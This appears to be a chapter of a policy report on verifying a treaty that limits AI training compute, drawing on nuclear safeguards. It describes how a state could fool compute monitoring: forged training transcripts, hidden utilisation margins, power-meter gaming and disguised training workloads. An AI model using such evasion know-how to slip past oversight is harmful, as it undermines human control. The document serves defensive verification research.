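Uranium and plutonium carry evidence of what their owner has done with them. An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment with a radiation detector to tell natural uranium, reactor fuel and weapons material apart. The uranium's chemical form shows how much work remains before it could go into a bomb. Fuel that leaves a reactor after a short time yields plutonium better suited to bombs than fuel that stays in for years, so unusually early unloading is a warning sign.

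These traces matter because the same plant can serve either purpose. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that the same types of centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb uranium. The operator only has to run them for longer and connect them differently. But the difference shows up in the uranium produced and in dust at the plant. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors took samples at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60 percent, and found particles enriched to 83.7 percent. The particles didn't establish what had happened, but they gave the inspectors a reason to ask. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations.

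Computing leaves no physical trace in a chip that shows what the chip was used for. A chip that helped with a training run of 10^26 operations last month is physically the same as one that served a chatbot or forecast the weather. Even a training run that is useful to society and one that is criminal need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Inspectors therefore need either a record that the chips made while they were running or measurements that someone took at the time.

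### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

Shavit's proposal relies on records. It uses the fact that, during training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, which change at every step. The scheme works like this:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match, and saves it where the operator can't alter it.
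2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run, containing the settings, the training data in order and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. At first it gives inspectors only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the saved hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.
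4. Inspectors re-run a few short stretches of the training. They start from one saved copy of the weights, process the recorded data and compare the result with the next saved copy. Small differences are normal, because computing hardware doesn't reproduce a training run exactly.
5. If the transcript holds up, inspectors can work out from it how many operations the run took.

One incriminating chip in the sample is enough. With inspections every *T* days, the number of chips to sample is

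$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-fT}\right)\right)}$$

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, *H* the threshold in operations, *C* the number of chips, *a* the operations each chip can do in a day and *f* the number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction *H*/(*aTC*) is the smallest share of the chips that could have done the run, and the last bracket is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot. For the state with a million H100s and a threshold of 10^26 operations, inspecting about 62 chips a month would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of at least twice the threshold. The estimate assumes a run that large because a snapshot from before the run reached 10^26 operations isn't evidence of a violation. To catch smaller runs, inspectors would set *H* lower and sample more chips.

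Shavit also estimated that catching runs of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, and the actual stock at the end of 2025 was equal to roughly 22 million, so the staffing still looks manageable.

Forged transcripts are a bigger problem. Shavit adapted the re-running step from "proof-of-learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to fake those proofs. A government would be better placed than most forgers, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the fake than it used on the training. To make forgery harder, Shavit suggests requiring the developer to register a hash of its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet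 know which weights the chips will record. The developer could also have to generate each model's starting weights from a known random-number generator, which would stop it from presenting one long run as several short ones. None of these measures is provably secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) still lists tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run among the open problems.

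AI chips also do non-AI work, such as climate modelling, which produces no weights to record. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from AI work, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme would then cover only the chips the state allowed inspectors to monitor. If the state in the worked example exempted 32,500 chips for weather research, it could use them for the 90-day run.

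Baker and colleagues suggest ways to shrink the exemption. The operator could move such work to ordinary processors, or do it with a neural network so that inspectors can check it like any other AI workload. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator could show inspectors the code. This should be easy enough for weather forecasts, but a state that simulates its nuclear weapons on the same kind of chip will not show them the code.

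### Making the declared work add up

Baker and colleagues take an approach closer to accounting. Inspectors confirm the operator's declared work, then check whether it accounts for nearly all of the cluster's capacity. If it does, there was no room for a large hidden run. They argue that computing power suits this approach better than the other things AI developers need, because it is fairly specialised and physically large. Data and algorithms take up hardly any space. Electricity needs large power plants, but it also serves homes and factories, so accounting for it would require inspectors to examine a great deal of activity unrelated to AI.

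Three kinds of equipment could supply the evidence. Security features inside the chips could record what they do in the most detail, but inspectors would have to trust the chips and whoever made them. Network taps could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Power meters and other sensors could go into existing data centres without touching the chips, but they reveal much less. (Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which makes six "layers" of verification.)

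With sensors alone, the simplest method is to compare the number of hours the chips were switched on with the number the declared work should have taken. This requires knowing the chips' utilisation, the share of their peak speed that they achieve. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the programmers' skill.

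### A budget for 100,000 chips

Suppose one of the state's clusters has 100,000 H100s and runs them all year, which comes to 36.5 million chip-days. The operator declares 1.09 × 10^27 operations of training and inference, and inspectors have confirmed them by re-running samples. The unexplained chip-days are

$$U = N\,T - \frac{C_{dec}}{p\,u}$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *T* the number of days, *C_dec* the declared operations, *p* a chip's peak operations per day and *u* the utilisation.

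The operator says that its chips averaged 35 percent of peak speed. In that case the declared work took the whole year and nothing is missing. But better programmers might have done the same work in less time and used the rest for something else:

| Utilisation actually achieved | Chip-days needed for the declared work | Chip-days left over | Operations they could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 36.5 million | 0 | 0 |
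| 36% | 35.5 million | 1.0 million | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 38% | 33.6 million | 2.9 million | 9.4 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 31.9 million | 4.6 million | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 45% | 28.4 million | 8.1 million | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 25.6 million | 10.9 million | 4.7 × 10^26 |

For each percentage point of uncertainty about utilisation, a developer could hide 3.1 × 10^25 operations, so a little over three points is enough to hide a run at the threshold. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach about 50 percent utilisation in training. If an inspector can't rule out that level here, the developer could be hiding a run of more than four times the threshold.

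For the state's full million chips, the margin is a tenth as large, so inspectors would have to know average utilisation over the year to within a third of a percentage point. Inspectors counting operations would therefore face the same difficulty they have with plutonium at Rokkasho. Closing the budget every quarter would help less than it seems to, because the state could spread the run over spare hours in several quarters.

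One remedy is for inspectors to credit the declared work with only the chip-days that an efficient team would have needed, and to make the operator show how it used the rest. An honest but inefficient operator would always have a gap in its accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help, perhaps with compensation, because efficient operation would also save them money. This would be awkward between rivals, because it means teaching the other side to get more out of its chips.

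Another remedy is to limit what the leftover hours could be used for. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the data connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text going into and out of a chatbot, but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. A group of 128 H100s working alone at 40 percent of peak speed would need more than 60 years to perform 10^26 operations. If the state kept 900,000 of its chips in such groups, inspectors would need a detailed budget only for the other 100,000.

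The hardware change is fairly small, and inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code. The main threat to the idea is progress in distributed training, since developers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips. An agreement would have to tighten the limit on that communication as training methods improved, and at some point the limit would slow ordinary inference.

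### What a power meter can rule out

A power meter seems to offer a way around the uncertainty about utilisation, because every operation uses energy and the operator can't tamper with a meter that inspectors own. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a meter would miss if the operator were trying to fool it. The meter gives the total energy

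$$E = r_{dec}\,C_{dec} + r_{hid}\,C_{hid} + E_0$$

where *C_dec* and *C_hid* are the declared and hidden operations, each *r* is the average energy per operation, and *E_0* is overhead, such as the power that an idle chip draws. The inspector sees only *E*, and the operator has a good deal of control over everything else.

In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible. An operator can therefore do the declared work with unusually little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, and the total will still look consistent with the declaration.

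Kimpson and colleagues report their result as the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of the work the machine could do at peak speed in the same time. The right-hand column below applies their figures to the 100,000 H100s for a year, but only as an illustration, because they measured single A100s.

| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden share of capacity | On 100,000 H100s for a year |
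|---|---|---|
| The meter reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as the AI workloads tested | 0.071 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Also that the chips never cool down to a cold start | 0.059 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. These figures are upper limits, which assume that every factor favors the cheater at once. But when Kimpson and colleagues tried to cheat on a real A100, they hid work equal to 0.41 of its capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

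The improvement from 1.16 to 0.34 also requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and they have no deployable way to measure it securely. Without it, the figure stays at about 1. Even if every assumption holds, an operator could hide almost twice the threshold in a year on the 100,000-chip cluster. A meter for a whole building would probably do worse, because it would also pick up the cooling equipment. Power readings are useful as one check among several, but they can't account for all the compute.

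### Telling training from inference

Inspectors have an easier task if the state has declared a cluster for inference only, because they need to know only whether the chips did any training, not how much work they did. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably classify a chip's work as training, inference or something unrelated to AI. Several teams have since tested this.

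Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers were trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster, and used signals such as power consumption, network traffic, and processor and memory use. This accuracy applies to cooperative settings, where users have no reason to disguise their work.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a classifier could detect deliberately disguised training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, reading nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Of the 867 training runs, 421 used some trick to avoid detection, such as mixing training with inference, slowing the chip down or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Over five rounds, they alternated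 between inventing new tricks and retraining the classifier to catch them. Its overall accuracy was 98.2 percent. To test it on unfamiliar tricks, they also left one family of tricks at a time out of the classifier's training data. It then detected fewer than 90 percent of the runs in five of the 20 families, and its accuracy on the hardest workloads was between 43 and 87 percent.

The classifier also mistook 3.06 percent of other work for training. Applied once to a million chips all doing other work, it would flag about 30,600, nearly as many as the 32,500 that a state would need for the 90-day run. Repeated readings would clear some of these chips, but not those whose normal work consistently resembles training. The method also works only if the operator cannot alter the counters, and a government that owns the chips could probably alter the counters on today's chips.

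Measuring from outside the chip avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables, taking millions of readings a second. The tests covered inference, several kinds of training, and work unrelated to AI. Training stood out because the current dips when the chip updates the weights, and the dip can remain visible even when the operator surrounds it with inference. The method was 97 percent accurate, but it didn't withstand every attempt to disguise the work. Putting a probe on every chip in a large data centre would also mean installing and guarding a lot of equipment.

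Kimpson and the same colleagues therefore looked for a signal that a whole-building meter could pick up. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses the rhythm created by thousands of chips working in step during a training run. About once a second, the chips compute and then exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls. The rhythm speeds up and slows down because one slow chip delays all the others, so the researchers followed it with an algorithm that sonar operators developed for tracking a changing tone. In simulations, the algorithm detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms on 1 percent of inference recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

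They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only large variations in the amount of work between exchanges made training much harder to detect. The most effective version hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detector still caught 87 percent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

Hiding in this way also made training less efficient. In experiments with a 30-million-parameter language model, the most effective disguise required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a state would need about 63,000 chips for the 90-day run instead of 32,500, which would make the run easier to find by other means. However, results from such a small model are weak evidence of how much extra computation a frontier model would need.

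No one has yet tested the method on a real data centre. An operator could smooth the rhythm by putting batteries between the chips and the meter, and some grid operators may want such equipment anyway. Inspectors would then need another meter on the batteries or closer to the chips. Some legitimate large-batch inference has a similar rhythm and could trigger false alarms.

A more basic limitation is that the agreement in the worked example allows undeclared training below 10^26 operations. Detecting training on a cluster where small runs are legal doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors would also need to know the size of the run, which would again require measuring energy. Baker and colleagues also consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most rules, partly because developers increasingly use inference to generate training data. Classification is therefore most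 useful for clusters where the state has promised to do no training at all.

### What exists in 2026

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing computing hardware on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, and speculative. The ratings for monitoring, from April 2026, were:

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
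| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | They leave out privately owned data centres |
| Workload classification | Deployable now with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion | Operators can disguise the work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work between providers |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
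| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

On-chip counting would come closest to solving the budget problem, because inspectors could read the number of operations directly instead of inferring it. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are meant for debugging software, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure system would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. More generally, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature.

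Two of Ansari's criticisms are partly out of date. In April nobody had systematically tested classifiers against evasion or measured the false-alarm rate of power-based detection. Rahman and Tajdari ran systematic evasion tests in June, and Kimpson and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate in October, though only with simulated data. Shavit's full scheme and the technical layers that Baker and colleagues propose are still designs. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around those layers until much more research has been done.

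Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because greater access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement that started next month could put inspectors in the data centres and let them examine code and logs directly, but getting states to agree to this would be difficult.

### What else the inspectors would learn

States have good reasons to refuse such checks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. A state needs access to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later war. The conflict is worst in facilities where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

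Daley illustrates this with work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on two kinds of weapon. A missile silo is large and immobile and has one purpose, so a rival can count silos without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting one may also reveal a company's trade secrets. Large computing clusters are somewhere in between, because they are easy enough to see but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking for a forbidden run could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

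Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. AI makes the circle worse, because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same data, including data the rival collected years earlier. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

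The technical solution is to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the information behind it. In Shavit's scheme they hold only hashes, which commit the developer to its records without revealing them. The re-running takes place in a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have vetted, with no connection to the outside world. The developer loads its data and weights there, the agreed tests run, and inspectors learn only whether the records passed. Baker and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer is a single bit, while a large model's weights can take up terabytes, so nobody could steal a model through the test results.

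Daley supports this approach and calls the goal "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. But Daley considers it unproven that any system could achieve this for frontier computing against a hostile government. Even yes-or-no answers are dated, and the dates of a series of answers could reveal how often a laboratory starts a new run. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, the dates could reveal considerably more.

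Building the trusted cluster would also be difficult. Each side would have to believe that the other had not hidden a back door in its chips, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The cluster would need enough chips of the right type to reproduce the developer's work, and American companies design most such chips, so a Chinese government would have reason to distrust them.

Confidentiality is also hardest to maintain when the results are unclear. If the records fail a test or the budget leaves a gap, inspectors will want to know why, which a single bit can't show. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and more frequent sampling. If that fails, the tests could release more information, and eventually people might have to read the developer's code. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some of its clusters during the investigation.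 A state deciding whether to join would therefore have to weigh how much it might reveal in a dispute, even one that began with an honest mistake in its records.

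## Accounting for trained models and cheap inference

Even if inspectors could count every chip and every operation correctly, the trained model would leave the account as soon as training ended.

Apart from slow radioactive decay, plutonium is conserved. If a state ships 8 kilograms of it, its stock falls by 8 kilograms and the recipient's rises by the same amount, so inspectors can match the two reports. A model is a file of numbers, and someone who sends a copy still has the original. A material balance therefore can't detect the transfer, because the sender's closing stock is the same however many copies leave. Even a perfect record of training operations would show who made a model but not who holds it now.

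### The chips needed to train a model and to run it

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a sense of the difference. (A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.) A common rule of thumb for the operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, a word or piece of a word, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the model's size as 1 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion at a time, and the training data as 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, not counting later fine-tuning. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would take 970 H100s about 90 days.

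Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the weights of Kimi K2.6, a later model of the same size, at 500 gigabytes when each weight takes up four bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the model with room left for users' text. Training therefore needs about 120 times as many chips as running one copy, for three months. Copying the weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than seven minutes.

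The strictest of the treaty proposals, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. That would be enough to run two copies of Kimi K2.6.

The server does not have to be new, either. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a model with 284 billion weights on a single server of AMD MI250 chips, which date from 2021. At maximum reasoning effort, the same model beat Kimi K2.6 on code and mathematical reasoning, according to its developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

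Larger models need more chips to run, but not many more. The model card for *Kimi K3*, whose weights are also public, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 H100s, so three eight-chip servers would be enough. If a model of that size took 10^26 operations to train, a state would need 32,500 chips for 90 days to train it and 24 chips to run it.

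### How quickly running a model gets cheaper

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how the price of a given level of performance changes over time. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged, then compared models with similar scores, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

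Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and part from competition between providers. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which carry little markup because anyone can offer them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about a factor of 3 a year. This figure is more useful for compute accounting because an H100-equivalent already allows for better chips, and profit margins are irrelevant to an inspector. If the trend continues, work that takes 1,000 H100-equivalents today will take about 330 in a year and 110 in two.

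The rate of decline varies widely around the average. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) arrives at the same range of 5 to 10, "very roughly". In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, but it did so in eight months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it now considers those figures weak evidence, partly because they leave out reasoning models, which use many more tokens.

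### Large-scale use still takes chips

Mass deployment remains detectable as prices fall, because every copy of a model has to run on chips. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for one user as for hundreds, so operators serve many users together. Epoch AI used this to estimate how many tokens the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

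The right-hand column below shows, based on those estimates, how much hardware a million simultaneous users would need if each received 35 tokens a second.

| Text the model reads before each 1,000-token reply | Output of the 3.4 million chips, tokens per second | H100-equivalents for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 15,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 51,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 620,000 |

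Whether compute accounting can detect large-scale use of a model depends heavily on the kind of use. A state with a million declared H100-equivalents could run a chatbot for a million people on 15,000 of them (1.5 percent), fewer than the 32,500 it would need for a secret 90-day training run. But a million software agents, each working through a large body of code, would need more than half of the declared stock. These figures are for one efficient model on recent chips, and a larger model would need more.

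Actual deployments are large enough to detect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to inference for around a billion users. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million, slightly more than the state in the worked example has.

The H100-equivalent is a poor unit for inference because it measures arithmetic speed, whereas producing tokens often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H20 chip for China has about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, yet IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that it is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. A state with a million H20s would appear in the register with about 150,000 H100-equivalents, but could serve as many users as a state with 1.2 million H100s. The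 gap may be growing, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. A register could correct for this fairly easily by recording each chip's memory size and bandwidth as well as its speed.

### Ord on inference and training thresholds

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that, within limits, ten times more inference on a task improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might therefore match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. In the worked example, the smaller model would never have to be declared.

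The extra inference is expensive if everyone uses it, but not if only a few people do. A 1,000-token answer from a model like Kimi K2 takes roughly 6.4 × 10^13 operations. Ten thousand times that would keep one H100 busy for 27 minutes at 40 percent of peak speed. A government with a hundred important questions could answer them all on a single chip in two days, while a million such questions a day would occupy about 19,000 chips. (Inference often runs well below 40 percent, so the true numbers are probably several times higher.)

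Ord draws a similar distinction for stolen weights. If most of the cost of using a model is inference, a thief who wants to run it as a business saves little by getting the weights for free, but one who wants help with a single biological weapon can still afford the inference, and more models become good enough to provide that help. Ord also points out that a new model would have less effect on its first day if each task takes 100 times more inference, because the developer's chips could handle only one percent as many tasks at once.

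He doesn't conclude that regulators should give up training thresholds. Extra inference often stops helping after a while, and models with a lot of training compute benefit from it too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most compute behind them. He considers keeping a threshold of 10^26 and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models trained to reason at length. This would cover models of Kimi K2's size but make the rule more complicated. Another option is to test what models can do when given a lot of inference compute.

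In its reply to a related essay by Ord, Epoch AI accepts that heavy reasoning is expensive at first but doubts that it stays expensive. If prices fell tenfold each year, a job that an AI system can do for $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. The first users of a new capability are relatively easy for inspectors to notice because they need a lot of hardware, but the number of chips that inspectors have to look for keeps shrinking.

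### Inference as a source of training data

Developers also use inference to make better models. They have a strong model produce many proofs or computer programs, check which work, and train the next model on the best. Ord describes a more ambitious version that repeats the cycle, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to find a good move, and DeepMind then trained it to predict that move without searching. The improved program searched better, which gave it better moves to learn from. Within three days it was beating the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none against that version. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory repeat the cycle successfully with a language model, and he thought the process might well stall.

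Inference complicates compute accounting because a cluster that only runs inference may be generating synthetic data for a training run. Keeping chips in groups of 128 with slow outside links would not prevent this, because synthetic training data is text, which slow links can carry. Nine hundred thousand H100s in such groups, running at 10 percent of peak speed, could spend 10^26 operations on generating data in 13 days without exceeding the limit on their links.

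An agreement could count the operations used to generate training data towards the training run, as the recitals of the EU's AI Act suggest. These operations are hard to track, because a developer can save the answers its model produced for paying customers and decide months later to train on them. Inspectors would have to trace the new model's training data back to the chips that generated it. The training transcripts that Shavit proposed record the data, so they would help, but only for runs that the state declares.

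### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If those outputs include written reasoning, the student learns to imitate the steps as well as the answers. The student can be much smaller than the teacher, and its developer needs only the teacher's outputs, not its weights.

Suppose a teacher the size of Kimi K2 writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a developer uses them to train an existing model that uses 13 billion weights per token:

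| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Teacher writes the solutions (2 × 32 billion × 10 billion) | 6.4 × 10^20 |
| Student trains on them (6 × 13 billion × 10 billion) | 7.8 × 10^20 |
| **Total** | **1.4 × 10^21** |

The total is about 70,000 times smaller than the 10^26 threshold, and an eight-chip server could do that many operations in five or six days at 40 percent of peak speed. Someone also had to train the teacher and pretrain the student. Those runs may have been very large, but they could have happened years earlier or in another country. If the developer buys the teacher's answers from a foreign company, even the 6.4 × 10^20 operations used to generate them appear in someone else's account.

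*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the effect as decoupling a model's capabilities from the original training run. A threshold could in principle add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but then every small model distilled from a large one would count as large, including thousands of harmless ones. Inspectors would also have to find out which model was the teacher. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent way to verify that developers haven't used distillation to get around a threshold.

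Distillation has limits. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, whatever it learns from, and it finds heavily distilled models more brittle. Such models also tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so benchmark comparisons probably overstate how much of the teacher model's ability the student has acquired.

### A lead of a few months

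The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly indicates how long a new capability stays with its developer. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the open models lagged by an average of four months on its general capability index. The lag was 6 to 7 months for hacking and other cybersecurity skills, according to an October 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

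Either way, the lead is short compared with the time a diplomatic dispute takes. Inspectors who discovered a secret training run six months late might find that anyone could already download a model about as good.

The open models didn't necessarily need a large run either. Kimi K2's pre-training used about a thirtieth of the 10^26-operation threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so by the same rule of thumb its pre-training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2's, to reach the threshold. A duty to declare runs above 10^26 operations might therefore capture the models that first reach frontier capabilities but miss the open models that make those capabilities widely available.

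### What a regime could control

Model weights are what everyone wants to keep from spreading, but controlling them directly would be like nuclear containment and surveillance without accountancy. Guards and cameras can watch a building's exits, and a limit on outgoing data can slow down a theft, but the limit must be high enough to let the model's normal output through. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6 can produce 400,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes of text per token, a connection just fast enough for that output could carry out all 500 gigabytes of the model's weights in under four days. A connection sized for the output of a hundred racks could do it in less than an hour.

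Developers have good reason to take such precautions against theft, but the precautions are much less useful between states, because the government under inspection already has the weights. An inspector could use a hash to confirm that a particular file is on a particular server, but no inspection can establish that there isn't another copy elsewhere. The precautions serve no purpose once a developer has published the weights.

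Accounting for training is still the best opportunity to detect a new frontier model before it spreads, because a large run uses a great many chips and there are no finished copies until it ends. It provides little information about what a state can do with models it already has or gets from elsewhere.

Counting deployed capacity fills some of that gap. Copying a model can't defeat the count, because running a thousand copies takes about a thousand times the hardware of running one. The count can use the same chip register, but inspectors would have to rely on the register more than on satellite images, because inference works well in many small data centres. Capacity also sets only an upper limit on use. To learn which model the chips are running, and for what, inspectors would need methods like those in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which rates twenty ways of governing inference. Fifteen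 build on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

An agreement between states should probably count training and deployed capacity together and leave the protection of weights to their owners. That would cover new frontier models and the mass use of old ones, but not small-scale misuse. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on unpatched versions, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Counting chips would not detect work on that scale.

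## Searching for undeclared stocks and sites

Counting chips and checking training records both start from what a state has declared, so neither can reveal a building the state left off its list. Inspectors have to search for such buildings separately. The IAEA had little power to do so before 1991, when the world learned that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme alongside the facilities the agency inspected.

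### Iraq's correct but incomplete accounts

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the areas under safeguards (two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store) took up little more than a quarter of the site. According to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to those under inspection. The safeguards agreement essentially confined inspectors to certain points in declared facilities and gave the agency little information about nuclear activities elsewhere in the country.

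After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons, and told the IAEA to check. The first team arrived in May 1991 and quickly located most of the safeguarded material, including irradiated fuel that Iraq had buried in farmland during the bombing. The accounts were largely correct for that material. But in July Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment and declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium, about 40 significant quantities at 10 tonnes each. Iraq had bought some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted the rest from phosphate ore at home.

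Inspectors found Iraq's enrichment programme through site visits and photographs rather than material balances. At Tarmiya, they noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first team had left. Veterans of the wartime American bomb project studied photographs of the Tarmiya buildings, and the discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes electromagnetically. The board of 1946 had worried that inspectors could not search for a kind of factory they had never heard of. Iraq's method was known, but the United States had abandoned it decades earlier and most experts considered it obsolete.

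Even with good intelligence, inspectors struggled to catch the equipment in place. When they asked to enter the military camp that held the magnets, Iraq kept them out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The next time, the team arrived at another camp without warning. While guards held them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

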